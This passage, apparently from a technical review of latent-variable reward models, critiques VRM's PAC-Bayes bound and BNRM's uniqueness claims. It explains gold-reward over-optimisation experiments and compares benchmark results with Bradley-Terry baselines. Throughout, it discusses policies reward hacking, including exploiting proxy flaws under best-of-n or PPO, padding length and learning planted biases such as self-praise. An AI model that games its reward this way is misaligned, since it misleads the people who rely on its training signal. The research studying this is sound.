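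VRM has no latent variable for the annotator. It draws $w$ separately for each comparison, so it cannot use one of a person's choices to help explain another. This makes no difference on UltraFeedback, because GPT-4 supplied all the labels. On data from many people, VRM could not distinguish split votes that came from two consistent groups from split votes that came from people who were all undecided.

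*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) makes the stronger claim that binary choices are fundamentally insufficient for adapting to a new person. The proof concerns a transformer with one linear-attention layer. The transformer multiplies each of the person's choices by the difference between the two responses' features, averages the results, and applies a fixed linear map to estimate the person's weights on those features. The average is a nonlinear function of the weights, so no fixed linear map can recover them correctly for everyone.

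With one feature that always differs by one unit and a person's weight of $\theta$, the average is $\tanh(\theta/2)$. A linear map that correctly recovers a weight of 1 would estimate a weight of 4 as about 2.1, and predict 89% for a choice whose true probability is 98%. This is a limitation of the network, since inverting the function would recover the exact weight from the average. The average also determines the weights of several features if their differences vary in every direction, as Sun and colleagues assume. Their remedy is to add response times, which indicate how strong a preference is. That may help with limited data, but binary choices are sufficient in principle when the features are known. The weights remain ambiguous in VRM because the features are also learned.

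### Whether BNRM's factors are unique

Duan and colleagues claim that BNRM's factors are guaranteed to be unique up to order and scale. They rely on Gillis and Rajkó's *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022), which studies when a non-negative matrix can be factored into two non-negative matrices in only one way. In a topic model, for example, the matrix might record how often each word occurs in each document. Documents that share topics reuse the same groups of words, and this pattern can reveal the topics.

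A reward model gives each response only one reward, so the corresponding matrix has a single column. BNRM splits that column into 1,024 factor values per response and a column of 1,024 weights. In the earlier example with accuracy, clarity and length, the two responses had rewards of 2.60 and 1.71. A model with one factor that took those values and had a weight of 1 would produce the same rewards, as would many other combinations of factor values and weights. The data also contain only comparisons between responses, not the rewards themselves.

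The condition that Duan and colleagues cite does not support the guarantee, whether the 1,024 weights form a column or a row. It requires some row of the weight matrix to have just one non-zero entry, belonging to the factor in question. If the weights form a column, each row has only one entry, so every positive weight meets the condition trivially, and meeting it gives no information about what distinguishes the factors. If they form a row, as in the usual layout of a topic model, the condition allows only one factor in the model to have a non-zero weight.

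Even matrices with several columns don't always have unique factors. Gillis and Rajkó give an example of a matrix with seven rows and four columns, built from four factors. Two of the factors are identifiable, but the other two fail the condition and are not identifiable. Multiplying the original matrix by an identity matrix gives another valid factorisation, in which those two factors include part of a third.

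Duan and colleagues also tested stability by retraining BNRM twice with the original setup, once with a different language model and once on a different dataset. They report that seven families of factors recur in all settings. The table lists the factor numbers for four of them.

| Family | Main run | Second run | Third run | Different model | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety refusal | 343, 433 | 205, 823, 917 | 396, 966 | 428, 749 | 65, 662, 958 |
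| Unsafe compliance | 691 | 823 | 411, 422 | 146, 456 | 662 |
| Mathematical style | 918 | 536, 821 | none | none | 856 |
| Low-quality output | 2 | none | 93, 839 | 285 | 1 |

Only four of the seven families appear in every setting. Mathematical style is missing twice, low-quality output is missing once, and repetition of the prompt is missing from the second run. The factor numbers also differ, but this isn't a problem because they have no meaning across runs.

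In the second run, factor 823 represents both safety refusal and unsafe compliance, as does factor 662 on the different dataset. These factors may detect that a prompt concerns a dangerous subject. That would be a recurring pattern but a poor basis for a reward, as with factor 343 in the main run, because it would raise the reward for both safe refusals and harmful answers.

It is hard to judge how similar the runs are overall because Duan and colleagues match factors by broad descriptions, and with 1,024 factors there are many chances to find one that fits. A more direct test of stability would correlate the factors' values on the same responses across runs and compare the best matches with those expected by chance.

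### VRM's bound on new comparisons

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. Liu and colleagues derive theirs from a PAC-Bayes theorem that McAllester published in 1999. Such theorems apply to predictions made by drawing a predictor at random from a distribution $Q$, chosen after seeing the training data. Another distribution over predictors, $P$, is fixed beforehand. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training data,

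$$R \le \hat R + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) + \ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \frac{5}{2}\ln N + 8}{2N-1}}$$

Here $R$ is the error rate on new data, $\hat R$ is the error rate on the training data and $N$ is the number of training examples. For VRM, an error means ranking the rejected response at least as high as the preferred one. The KL term grows the further the training data moves the choice of predictor away from $P$.

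This penalty usually applies once to the whole predictor, so it matters less as the dataset grows. With $N = 60{,}000$, $\delta = 0.05$ and a KL divergence of 1,000 nats, the square root is 0.093, so the error on new data is at most 9.3 percentage points above the training error. With four times as much data and the same divergence, the margin falls to 4.7 points.

VRM's bound instead adds up the KL terms for the weights and features of every training comparison. If the average is $\bar k$ nats, the total is $N\bar k$, and dividing by about $2N$ leaves $\bar k/2$, which more data don't reduce. The bound on the error rate includes the square root of this quantity, so with $N = 60{,}000$, an average of 0.5 nats adds 0.50 and an average of 2 nats adds 1.0. An error rate can't exceed 1, so a bound of 1 or more is uninformative. The KL terms in the earlier medicine example were about 2.8 nats,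 and an average that high would put the bound above 1.

Reducing the KL terms can't rescue the bound. If VRM drew the features of both responses from the prior, it would rank them wrongly at least half of the time. To lower the error on a comparison to $e$, the encoders have to move away from the priors, and Pinsker's inequality gives the minimum cost:

$$\mathrm{KL} \ge 2\big(\tfrac{1}{2} - e\big)^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e + \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

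For example, a training error of 10% requires at least 0.32 nats, which add at least 0.40 to the bound. Averaging over many comparisons preserves the inequality, and the remaining terms only increase the total. VRM's bound on the error rate is therefore above 50%, the error rate of a coin toss, for any encoder, decoder and dataset.

### Where the proof goes wrong

Liu and colleagues first calculate the KL divergence for the latent variables of one comparison. In the final step of the proof, they replace it with the sum over all $N$ comparisons without justifying the change. McAllester's theorem requires a predictor that can handle any example, but the weights and features inferred from one comparison don't provide a prediction for another. The sum covers the latent variables of the whole training set, but still includes none for a new comparison.

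VRM applies its network to new comparisons, but the bound has no term for fitting the network's 4 billion parameters to the data, which can cause overfitting. If the parameters had been fixed before anyone saw the data, the bound would need no KL term. Hoeffding's inequality would then limit the gap between training error and error on new comparisons to 0.5 percentage points for 60,000 comparisons, at the same confidence level. The KL terms therefore loosen the bound to account for random draws that don't cause overfitting.

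An extreme case shows that this omission makes the theorem false as stated. A network could memorise the training comparisons, rank them correctly 60% of the time, and confidently rank every new pair the wrong way round. Feature means of 0.18 and −0.18 with standard deviations of 1 would give this 60% training accuracy, with a penalty of about 0.03 nats per comparison. The bound then limits the error on new data to about 53%, but the actual error is close to 100%. Although no one would train such a network on purpose, the theorem is supposed to cover it.

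A PAC-Bayes bound for the complete reward model would also have to account for changes to the network. With 60,000 comparisons, a gap of 10 percentage points allows a total of about 1,160 nats, which is very little for 4 billion parameters. Variational autoencoders raise a similar problem, because their encoders infer separate latent variables for each example. *Generalization in VAE and Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a paper on these models by Mbacke, Clerc and Germain, *Statistical guarantees for variational autoencoders using PAC-Bayesian theory*. Liu and colleagues don't cite that paper and instead apply McAllester's theorem directly to VRM's latent variables.

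They also claim that an ordinary reward model has a looser bound because its KL divergence is fixed and can't be optimised, but they give neither a bound for that model nor the fixed value. If the KL term covers only latent variables, an ordinary BT model has none, so its KL term is zero and the same formula would give it a margin of 1.8 percentage points, far tighter than VRM's. Like VRM's, this margin isn't a valid guarantee, because it ignores the fitted parameters. Even if both bounds were valid, the model with the tighter one could still make more errors, since each bound gives only an upper limit.

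### Responses produced by optimisation

A correct version of the theorem would cover new comparisons from the same distribution as the training data. Best-of-n and PPO change that distribution and favour responses that the reward model scores too highly.

Suppose one response in a thousand has a flaw that raises its reward model score one point above the rest, which are equally good and score the same. A random pair contains a flawed response about 0.2% of the time, so the flaw barely affects accuracy on ordinary comparisons. But a batch of 1,000 responses contains at least one flawed response 63% of the time, and best-of-n then selects a flawed one. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, the optimal policy produces flawed responses about 485,000 times as often as unflawed ones.

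An error guarantee transfers to best-of-n when $n$ is small. Choosing the best of $n$ responses makes any type of response at most $n$ times as common, so if 0.1% of responses have a flaw, at most 1% of the selected responses will have it when $n = 10$. At $n = 1{,}000$ the limit is 100% and no longer useful. The optimal policy can make a type of response up to $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ times as common, where $\Delta$ is the range of the rewards and $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. With a range of one point and $\beta = 0.05$, this factor is about 485 million.

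Ordinary test comparisons would have trouble detecting the flaw. Even for a reward model fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.5 percentage points with 60,000 comparisons, which is more than the 0.2% of pairs that the flaw affects. The error rate in VRM's theorem also counts only misranked pairs, while PPO responds to the size of the difference in reward. A misranked pair counts as one error whether the worse response scores 0.01 or 10 points too high.

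The theorem in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* also does not fully support the paper's claim that its KL term is guaranteed to prevent over-optimisation. The theorem shows that the best predicted probability for a training comparison stays below 1. With a uniform prior and $\lambda = 0.5$, it is 0.75 with one example in the input and 0.97 with sixteen. This discourages extreme score differences on the training data, but does not limit the score of an unfamiliar response that a policy discovers later.

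## How over-optimisation is measured

Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of optimisation, so Gao and colleagues used their gold reward model in place of human annotators. This let them score as many responses as they liked.

### The gold-reward experiment

The experiment has five steps:

1. The researchers choose a gold reward model. Gao and colleagues used the one with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT.
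2. A starting policy writes pairs of responses, and the gold model marks the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which 10% served for validation.
3. The researchers train a proxy reward model on these labels. Their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimise a policy against the proxy with best-of-n or PPO.
5. They score the responses with both models and plot the two scores against the KL divergence from the starting policy.

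The gold model is usually much larger than the proxy. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, this imitates real conditions, where human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. The two models' scores need a common scale because otherwise the gap between their curves depends on arbitrary units. Gao and colleagues therefore shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1, and rescaled the proxy scores using validation labels.

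With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, these formulas fitted the gold score $R$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the early gains and $\beta$, which is not the KL coefficient, sets how quickly they fade. Each method has its own values of both. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and falls back to zero at four times the KL divergence of the peak. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and falls back to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then confirmed its prediction at $n = 60{,}000$.

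They attribute the $\beta$ term mostly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, and find that it shrinks as the proxy gets larger. By this measure, a reward model is more resistant if it has a smaller $\beta$ than another of the same size trained on the same data. Policy size mattered less. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

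### The distance of best-of-n

Researchers can calculate the KL divergence for best-of-n without measuring anything. Let $u$ be the share of the starting policy's responses that score below a given response. For a random response, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$, its density is $n u^{n-1}$, so the divergence is

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

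At $n = 16$ this gives $2.773 - 0.938 = 1.835$ nats. The distance grows slowly, reaching 5.9 nats at $n = 1{,}000$ and 10 nats at $n = 60{,}000$. If no responses tie, the formula is the same for every reward model, so two reward models tested at the same $n$ are at the same distance.

Testing at a single distance can still give the wrong answer. The table applies the best-of-n formula to two imaginary reward models.

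| Reward model | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Gold score at $n = 16$ | Gold score at $n = 8{,}192$ | Peak gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.08 | 0.99 | 1.20, at 4.0 nats |
| B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.25, at 6.25 nats |

A looks better at $n = 16$, but B resists over-optimisation better.

Distances are not comparable between optimisation methods. PPO moves much further than best-of-n for the same gain in gold score, partly because a policy can drift in ways that affect neither the gold score nor the proxy score. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of against distance, the two methods looked more alike, although PPO reached a higher peak.

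The experiment also can't reveal flaws in the gold model. If the gold model rewarded confident falsehoods, a policy that learned to produce them would appear to improve. Gao and colleagues list this mismatch between labels and human intent as their main limitation. They also warn that reward models' errors are correlated, so a proxy may agree with its gold model more than it would with people.

### How the peak grows with data

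Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean formula for its effect. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed one that follows from two limits on how much a policy can gain. One limit is that, if gold rewards are normally distributed, a policy that stays within $K$ nats of its starting point can improve by at most $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. For best-of-$n$ sampling with $n = 16$, this limit is 1.92, and selection with a perfect reward model would gain 1.77.

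The data impose the other limit. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses and carries no information about the rest, so the researchers get

$$\text{gain} \le \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit. Ten times as much data supports about 2.3 more nats.

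Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 for each prompt, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached at any $n$. Reaching this peak requires stopping at the ideal $n$, which developers can't identify because they don't have the gold scores.

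For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a curve proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$ plus a constant explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak. With $\log M$ in place of $\sqrt{\log M}$, the curve explained 99.0%, and with $\sqrt{M}$ it explained 80.3%. Returns clearly diminish, but the data don't distinguish the two best formulas at this size, and the two extrapolate differently. To repeat the improvement gained by going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a developer would need about 1.2 billion comparisons under $\sqrt{\log M}$ and 150 million under $\log M$.

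With noiseless labels, the larger proxies supported $\sqrt{\log M}$ more strongly. For the noisy version, the researchers drew each label at random from the Bradley-Terry probability, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The pattern persisted with more scatter, and $\log M$ fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy. They did not test the largest proxy with noisy labels. They also approximated reinforcement learning by reweighting the same 8,192 responses towards high proxy scores, without training any policies. A trained policy could have found exploits that were absent from those responses.

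### What accuracy benchmarks predict

Measuring a reward model's accuracy on fixed comparisons takes much less compute than optimising a policy against it. RewardBench has 2,985 such comparisons. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether reward models detect subtle errors and score responses regardless of style. Neither benchmark includes responses from a policy optimised against the reward model under test, so a high score is only indirect evidence of resistance to over-optimisation.

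Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested how well scores on a harder benchmark predict a reward model's performance in use. Each question has at least four responses, usually one correct and three incorrect, and about 70% of the prompts come from unpublished human conversations. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a 0.87 correlation with results when the models selected the best of 16 responses on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. Scores on RM-Bench also tracked best-of-n results in code and mathematics. But best-of-16 moves the policy only 1.84 nats, so the 0.87 correlation is weak evidence about stronger optimisation.

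The relationship largely disappeared when Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as a comparison model that scored 60.3, provided the reward models matched the training setup. Results dropped sharply if the reward model started from a different base model than the policy or was trained on a different set of prompts. Malik and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint of each policy across several settings, so a policy that improved and then collapsed could still score well.

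*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found such a collapse with a reward model whose benchmark accuracy looked fine. The study compared two generative reward models, which write out their reasons before giving a verdict. Their accuracies differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. Training the same policy with either model raised the reward steadily, but one of the resulting policies kept improving on other tests while the other collapsed.

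Across all the reward models that Lai and colleagues used for training, the correlation between accuracy and policy performance was only 0.22 to 0.38. For a stricter score, which required both the right verdict and the right reasons, the correlation was 0.92 to 0.96. These figures come from a handful of models with similar accuracies, and Gemini 3 Pro both prepared the reference reasons and judged whether the models' reasons matched them. The stricter score can't be computed for VRM or an ordinary BT model, because neither produces written reasons.

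Other studies agree that accuracy is a poor guide to policy training:

- Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found a weak positive correlation in a synthetic experiment. Reward models with similar accuracy could differ considerably in over-optimisation.
- *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between top models' RewardBench scores and policy performance. Lai and colleagues point out that its policies learned from a fixed dataset, so it didn't test continued optimisation against a reward model.
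- *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared rankings on three personalised benchmarks with rankings after PPO. The rank correlations were 0.03, 0.14 and 0.37. These values fit a ranking of only six reward models, which is too few to distinguish any of them from zero.

This is partly because accuracy ignores the size of score differences. A reward model that scores three responses 0, 0.01 and 0.02 is as accurate as one that scores them 0, 1 and 2, but it provides a much weaker training signal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that true reward rises slowly when the starting policy's responses receive nearly equal scores. The same reward model can give widely spaced scores to one policy's responses and nearly equal scores to another's, so no benchmark that ignores the policy can fully predict the result of training.

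Slow learning can also look like resistance to over-optimisation. A reward model that scored every response equally would never cause over-optimisation, but it would be useless. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim et al., 2025) recommends using the degree of over-optimisation as a tool for designing benchmarks, not as the end goal.

### Win rates and capability tests

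A win rate is how often judges prefer the trained policy's response to another model's. Because judges often favour long answers, many researchers use length-controlled win rates, which estimate the result for answers of equal length. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised the reward score largely by making outputs longer, while response length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

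Controlling for length removes only one cue. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied policies that learn directly from preference pairs, and measured their quality by GPT-4 win rates instead of gold scores. Adding a length correction to the training objective changed the curve but did not prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

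Using a language model as the judge makes large evaluations affordable, but the judge may have the same biases as the training labels. For example, GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, so if GPT-4 is also the judge, a policy trained on that dataset could beat its rival by exploiting GPT-4's preferences. Using a different judge reduces this risk but does not eliminate it, because language models can share biases.

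Human judges are closer to the goal, but the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed most factual errors in assertive answers. Win rates estimated from small samples are also imprecise. With 400 comparisons and no ties, an observed win rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 55%.

Capability benchmarks with known answers avoid the judge's biases, but they cover only some of what people want from a response. The cause of a fall in accuracy can also be unclear. In one of Lai and colleagues' runs, the policy's score rose from 72.8 to 89.2 on a test of general conversation and fell from 67.6 to 64.2 on competition mathematics. This pattern could reflect a change in priorities rather than reward hacking.

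A stable benchmark score doesn't rule out reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies trained on rewards with a planted bias, such as a preference for self-praise. The biased reward kept rising while the unbiased reward levelled off or fell. The affected policies did worse on tests close to their training tasks, but some barely declined on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark.

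### Requirements for a fair comparison

A fair test of two reward models must train both on the same comparisons, not just the same number of them. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows how the choice of pairs affects the learned scores. Suppose that each pair contains the best of $N$ responses and another drawn independently. With unlimited data, a BT model scores a response at the 90th percentile about $0.59(N-1)$ higher than one at the median. The model therefore predicts that the better response wins 64% of the time if $N = 2$ and 91% if $N = 5$, even though the responses are the same. If one method also uses attribute scores, the test should include a version of that method without them, to separate the effect of its design from that of the extra labels.

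Both reward models need the same backbone, because its size affects $\beta$ and its relationship to the policy affects the results of PPO. They also need a similar search over learning rates and other settings, since a shared learning rate may suit only one of them.

Researchers should compare gold scores at the same KL divergence from the starting policy, using the same optimisation method. Matching the number of training steps is not enough, because a reward model with larger scores can push the policy further without being any easier to exploit. In the exact solution to the policy's objective, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the KL coefficient. The comparison should cover a range of KL divergences and continue past the point where the baseline's gold score peaks, since over-optimisation may not appear before then.

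The gold signal must be independent of the reward models under test. In a synthetic experiment, a separate gold model can both label the data and judge the policies, but the experiment then measures only errors in learning those labels. A claim about quality as people see it requires human judges, or at least a judge that did not supply the training labels. Researchers should not use the final test scores to choose settings or checkpoints.

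Finally, each method needs several runs with different random seeds. *SimHack* (2026), a study of when reward hacking begins during reinforcement learning, notes that repeated runs of one training recipe can start hacking at different times. If a new method and a baseline are equally resistant and each has one run, the new method will start hacking later half the time by chance. With three runs each, the chance that all of the new method's runs start hacking later than all of the baseline's is 1 in 20.

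## Results against Bradley-Terry reward models

In their developers' own tests, VRM and the other latent-variable reward models usually do better than ordinary BT models. Most of these tests measure accuracy on fixed comparisons or the quality of a policy at the end of training. Only a few track quality as optimisation gets stronger, which is necessary to support a claim about over-optimisation.

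### Accuracy on fixed comparisons

Liu and colleagues trained VRM and a Bradley-Terry model on UltraFeedback and tested both on RewardBench's four categories. They also tested them on UltraFeedback-Cleaned, a filtered version of the training dataset, but did not explain how they kept its test pairs out of training.

| Reward model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | "Total" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
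| BT | 94.0% | 93.0% | 76.7% | 86.6% | 89.0% |
| VRM | 97.1% | 94.2% | 85.4% | 89.7% | 92.4% |

The last column, "Total", is under the RewardBench heading, but its figures don't match the averages of the four categories, which are 87.6% for the BT model and 91.6% for VRM. In the text, Liu and colleagues report the column's figures as accuracy on UltraFeedback-Cleaned, so the label is almost certainly a mistake.

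The BT model's score of 93.0% on Chat Hard, the category of difficult chat prompts, is also surprising. Duan and colleagues list RewardBench results for eleven strong reward models and language-model judges, whose Chat Hard scores range from 76.1% to 89.7%. The largest, with 340 billion parameters, scored 87.1%. The BT model has 4 billion parameters and would rank above all eleven on Chat Hard, but its 76.7% on safety would put it below all of them in that category.

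All eleven also scored lower on Chat Hard than on ordinary chat, whereas four of the six other methods in Liu and colleagues' table scored higher on Chat Hard. Swapping the Chat Hard and Safety columns would make both reward models' results look ordinary, though two of the other rows would still be out of order. The largest gain, almost 9 points, would then be on difficult chat prompts instead of safety, which Liu and colleagues single out as a strength of VRM.

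Duan and colleagues' accuracy results are easier to interpret. They trained BNRM and the baseline models on 40,000 or 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a collection of preference datasets, using two small Gemma models as backbones. The table gives the RewardBench averages.

| Backbone and number of comparisons | BT | InfoRM | BNRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 64.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
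| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 68.2% | 72.7% | 73.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 40,000 | 75.7% | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 400,000 | 77.5% | 80.7% | 79.5% |

On RewardBench, BNRM beat the BT model every time, but InfoRM did too, by nearly as much. BNRM led InfoRM by at most 1.3 points and trailed it in the last row. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on non-negative factors or sparse weights. It may come from something BNRM and InfoRM share, such as noise in the latent variables during training. BNRM had a clearer advantage on held-out comparisons from Unified-Feedback itself, where it led InfoRM by 0.8 to 3.3 points.

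The gain also shrinks as the BT model improves. BNRM removed 23% of the BT model's errors in the first row and 9% in the last. When Duan and colleagues applied BNRM to a strong existing reward model with 8 billion parameters, its RewardBench score rose from 93.1% to 93.6%. They took the 93.1% from an earlier publication, so the comparison doesn't show whether another round of ordinary BT training would have helped as much.

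*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* shows the same pattern across four larger backbones. InfoRM raised RewardBench accuracy from 64.9% to 68.7% with Llama 2 and from 77.3% to 78.5% with Qwen 2.5, and Llama 3 and Mistral fell in between. On held-out comparisons from the training datasets, InfoRM and the BT model were about equally accurate, except that InfoRM was 2.4 points better with Llama 3 on harmfulness. InfoRM's advantage thus appears mainly on unfamiliar data, where a method that discards irrelevant detail should help.

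VRM is an exception to this pattern. If its RewardBench figures are right, it made about a third fewer errors than a BT model that was already 87.6% accurate. That would be a larger proportional reduction than BNRM or InfoRM achieved over much weaker models. This would be an important result, but the oddities in the table make it hard to rely on without a replication.

SMORM and CausalRM improved accuracy by similar amounts. With 400,000 comparisons, SMORM's Bradley-Terry head gained about as much on RewardBench from joint training as BNRM gained with Gemma 2B, though SMORM also used attribute scores. CausalRM gained 2.2 points over a Bradley-Terry model on mathematical problems and 2.6 points on those from other datasets.

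### Label noise and small datasets

Duan and colleagues also tested the reward models after swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of the training pairs. With 25% of 40,000 pairs swapped, RewardBench accuracy changed as follows.

| Backbone | BT, original labels | BT, noisy labels | BNRM, original labels | BNRM, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 64.5% | 61.1% | 72.5% | 67.6% |
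| Gemma 2 2B | 75.7% | 67.5% | 79.7% | 80.6% |

BNRM stayed well ahead of the BT model with noisy labels. The noise lowered BNRM's score more than the BT model's on the first backbone, but BNRM's score rose by 0.9 points on the second. Wrong labels are unlikely to make a reward model better, so the rise probably reflects ordinary variation between training runs. Duan and colleagues report one score per setting, with no measure of spread. If scores can vary by about a point between runs, most of the RewardBench differences between BNRM and InfoRM are too small to interpret.

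Random swaps are also a poor substitute for a spurious cue because they don't favour any particular kind of response. The noise experiment therefore supports the claim that BNRM learns well from unreliable labels, but not that it ignores systematic biases.

BNRM's most striking result with little data was on RewardBench, where BNRM trained on 1,000 comparisons matched a BT model trained on 20,000. A simpler explanation may be that the BT model's lower learning rate kept it too close to its starting point when it was trained on only 1,000 comparisons. If these runs used the listed settings, with two passes through the data in batches of 24, that training took only about 83 updates.

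The same difference could explain why BNRM learned faster with 40,000 comparisons. It passed 71.75% accuracy on validation data after a quarter of an epoch, a level the baselines struggled to reach after one and a half epochs. Training the BT model at several learning rates would show how much of either advantage comes from BNRM's design.

### Sensitivity to length and style

In the Hard subset of RM-Bench, the rejected responses are longer and better formatted than the preferred ones. On this subset, Duan and colleagues found that length correlated with reward at 0.488 for the BT model and 0.123 for BNRM. Length therefore accounts for about 24% of the variance in the BT model's rewards and 1.5% of the variance in BNRM's.

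This looks like strong evidence that BNRM relies less on length, though its accuracy on the same subset hardly improved. In the table, "elaborate" means longer and more heavily formatted.

| RM-Bench pairs | BT | BNRM |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, where the preferred response is more elaborate | 76.4% | 82.9% |
| Normal, where the styles are similar | 61.7% | 62.1% |
| Hard, where the rejected response is more elaborate | 33.6% | 36.3% |

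BNRM still chose the more elaborate wrong answer in nearly two thirds of the Hard pairs, whereas guessing would choose it in half. The difference between Easy and Hard accuracy, which reflects how much style affects the choice, grew from 42.8 to 46.6 points.

These results are compatible because the correlation is calculated across responses to many prompts, while accuracy depends on two responses to the same prompt. Refusals may explain part of the difference. They are usually short, so a reward model that scores them higher will show a weaker correlation with length, even if it still gives a higher score to the longer of two ordinary answers.

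Two of BNRM's most heavily weighted factors respond to refusals, which fits this explanation. The RM-Bench results by subject also fit it. BNRM's accuracy rose from 75.1% to 86.5% on safety prompts, but by only about 0.4 points on average on chat, mathematics and code. Researchers could test BNRM's resistance to padding directly by lengthening a response without adding content and measuring how much its reward changes.

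### Best-of-n

Duan and colleagues used a best-of-n experiment to measure how response quality changes as optimisation gets stronger. For each of 1,000 prompts, they sampled up to 405 responses and selected the one each reward model scored highest. The largest sample corresponds to a KL divergence of 5 nats from the starting policy. A 7-billion-parameter reward model built on Mistral provided the gold scores.

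With Gemma 2 2B, all the proxy scores rose as the number of samples grew, and the BT model's rose most. The gold scores had the opposite order, with BNRM's selections scoring highest and the BT model's lowest. Duan and colleagues say the BT model showed severe reward hacking while BNRM remained aligned with the gold reward. For the original Gemma 2B, they also report that BNRM aligned better with the gold reward.

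This comparison is the most direct evidence that BNRM resists over-optimisation better than a BT model. It evaluates the reward models at equal distances from the starting policy and checks their choices with a third model. The heights of the proxy curves are less informative, because the normalisation may not have put them on a common scale.

The main weakness is the gold model, which other researchers had trained on Unified-Feedback, the dataset that also supplied the proxies' comparisons. The gold model may therefore share any bias in that dataset's labels, such as a preference for long answers. The experiment also stops at 5 nats, whereas Gao and colleagues tested best-of-n up to 10 nats.

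Duan and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation as well. They cite a bound from sparse coding in which the error on new data depends on

$$\frac{\sqrt{s}}{\mu_s(\Phi)}$$

where $s$ is the number of active factors and $\mu_s(\Phi)$ measures how far any $s$ columns of the dictionary are from being linearly dependent. But BNRM's dictionary has only one number per factor, and any two numbers are linearly dependent. Whenever more than one factor is active, $\mu_s(\Phi)$ is zero and the bound is infinite. The evidence for BNRM's resistance to best-of-n is therefore empirical.

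Zhang and colleagues report that SMORM resists over-optimisation. SMORM has no variational latent variables, so this result suggests that richer supervision can also help.

### Policies trained with VRM

Liu and colleagues used PPO to train two policies, Qwen3-8B and a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B. Their table also includes six methods that learn directly from preference pairs, but only the comparison with ordinary PPO tests VRM as a replacement for a BT reward model.

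GPT-4o judged the results on three benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard report win rates against a reference model, with and without a correction for length or style. MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary PPO | Qwen2.5-7B, VRM | Qwen3-8B, ordinary PPO | Qwen3-8B, VRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 39.52% | 45.30% | 44.75% | 48.14% |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 39.79% | 50.38% | 55.33% | 52.03% |
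| Arena-Hard, raw | 55.3% | 65.5% | 60.4% | 84.0% |
| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 48.9% | 57.2% | 71.9% | 82.0% |
| MT-Bench | 7.81 | 7.98 | 8.44 | 8.58 |

VRM's best result was on Qwen2.5-7B, where it did better than ordinary PPO on every measure. Its largest lead on AlpacaEval, 10.6 points, came after correcting for length, so longer answers don't explain it. The correction raised VRM's win rate by 5.1 points and PPO's by 0.3, which suggests that VRM's answers were shorter.

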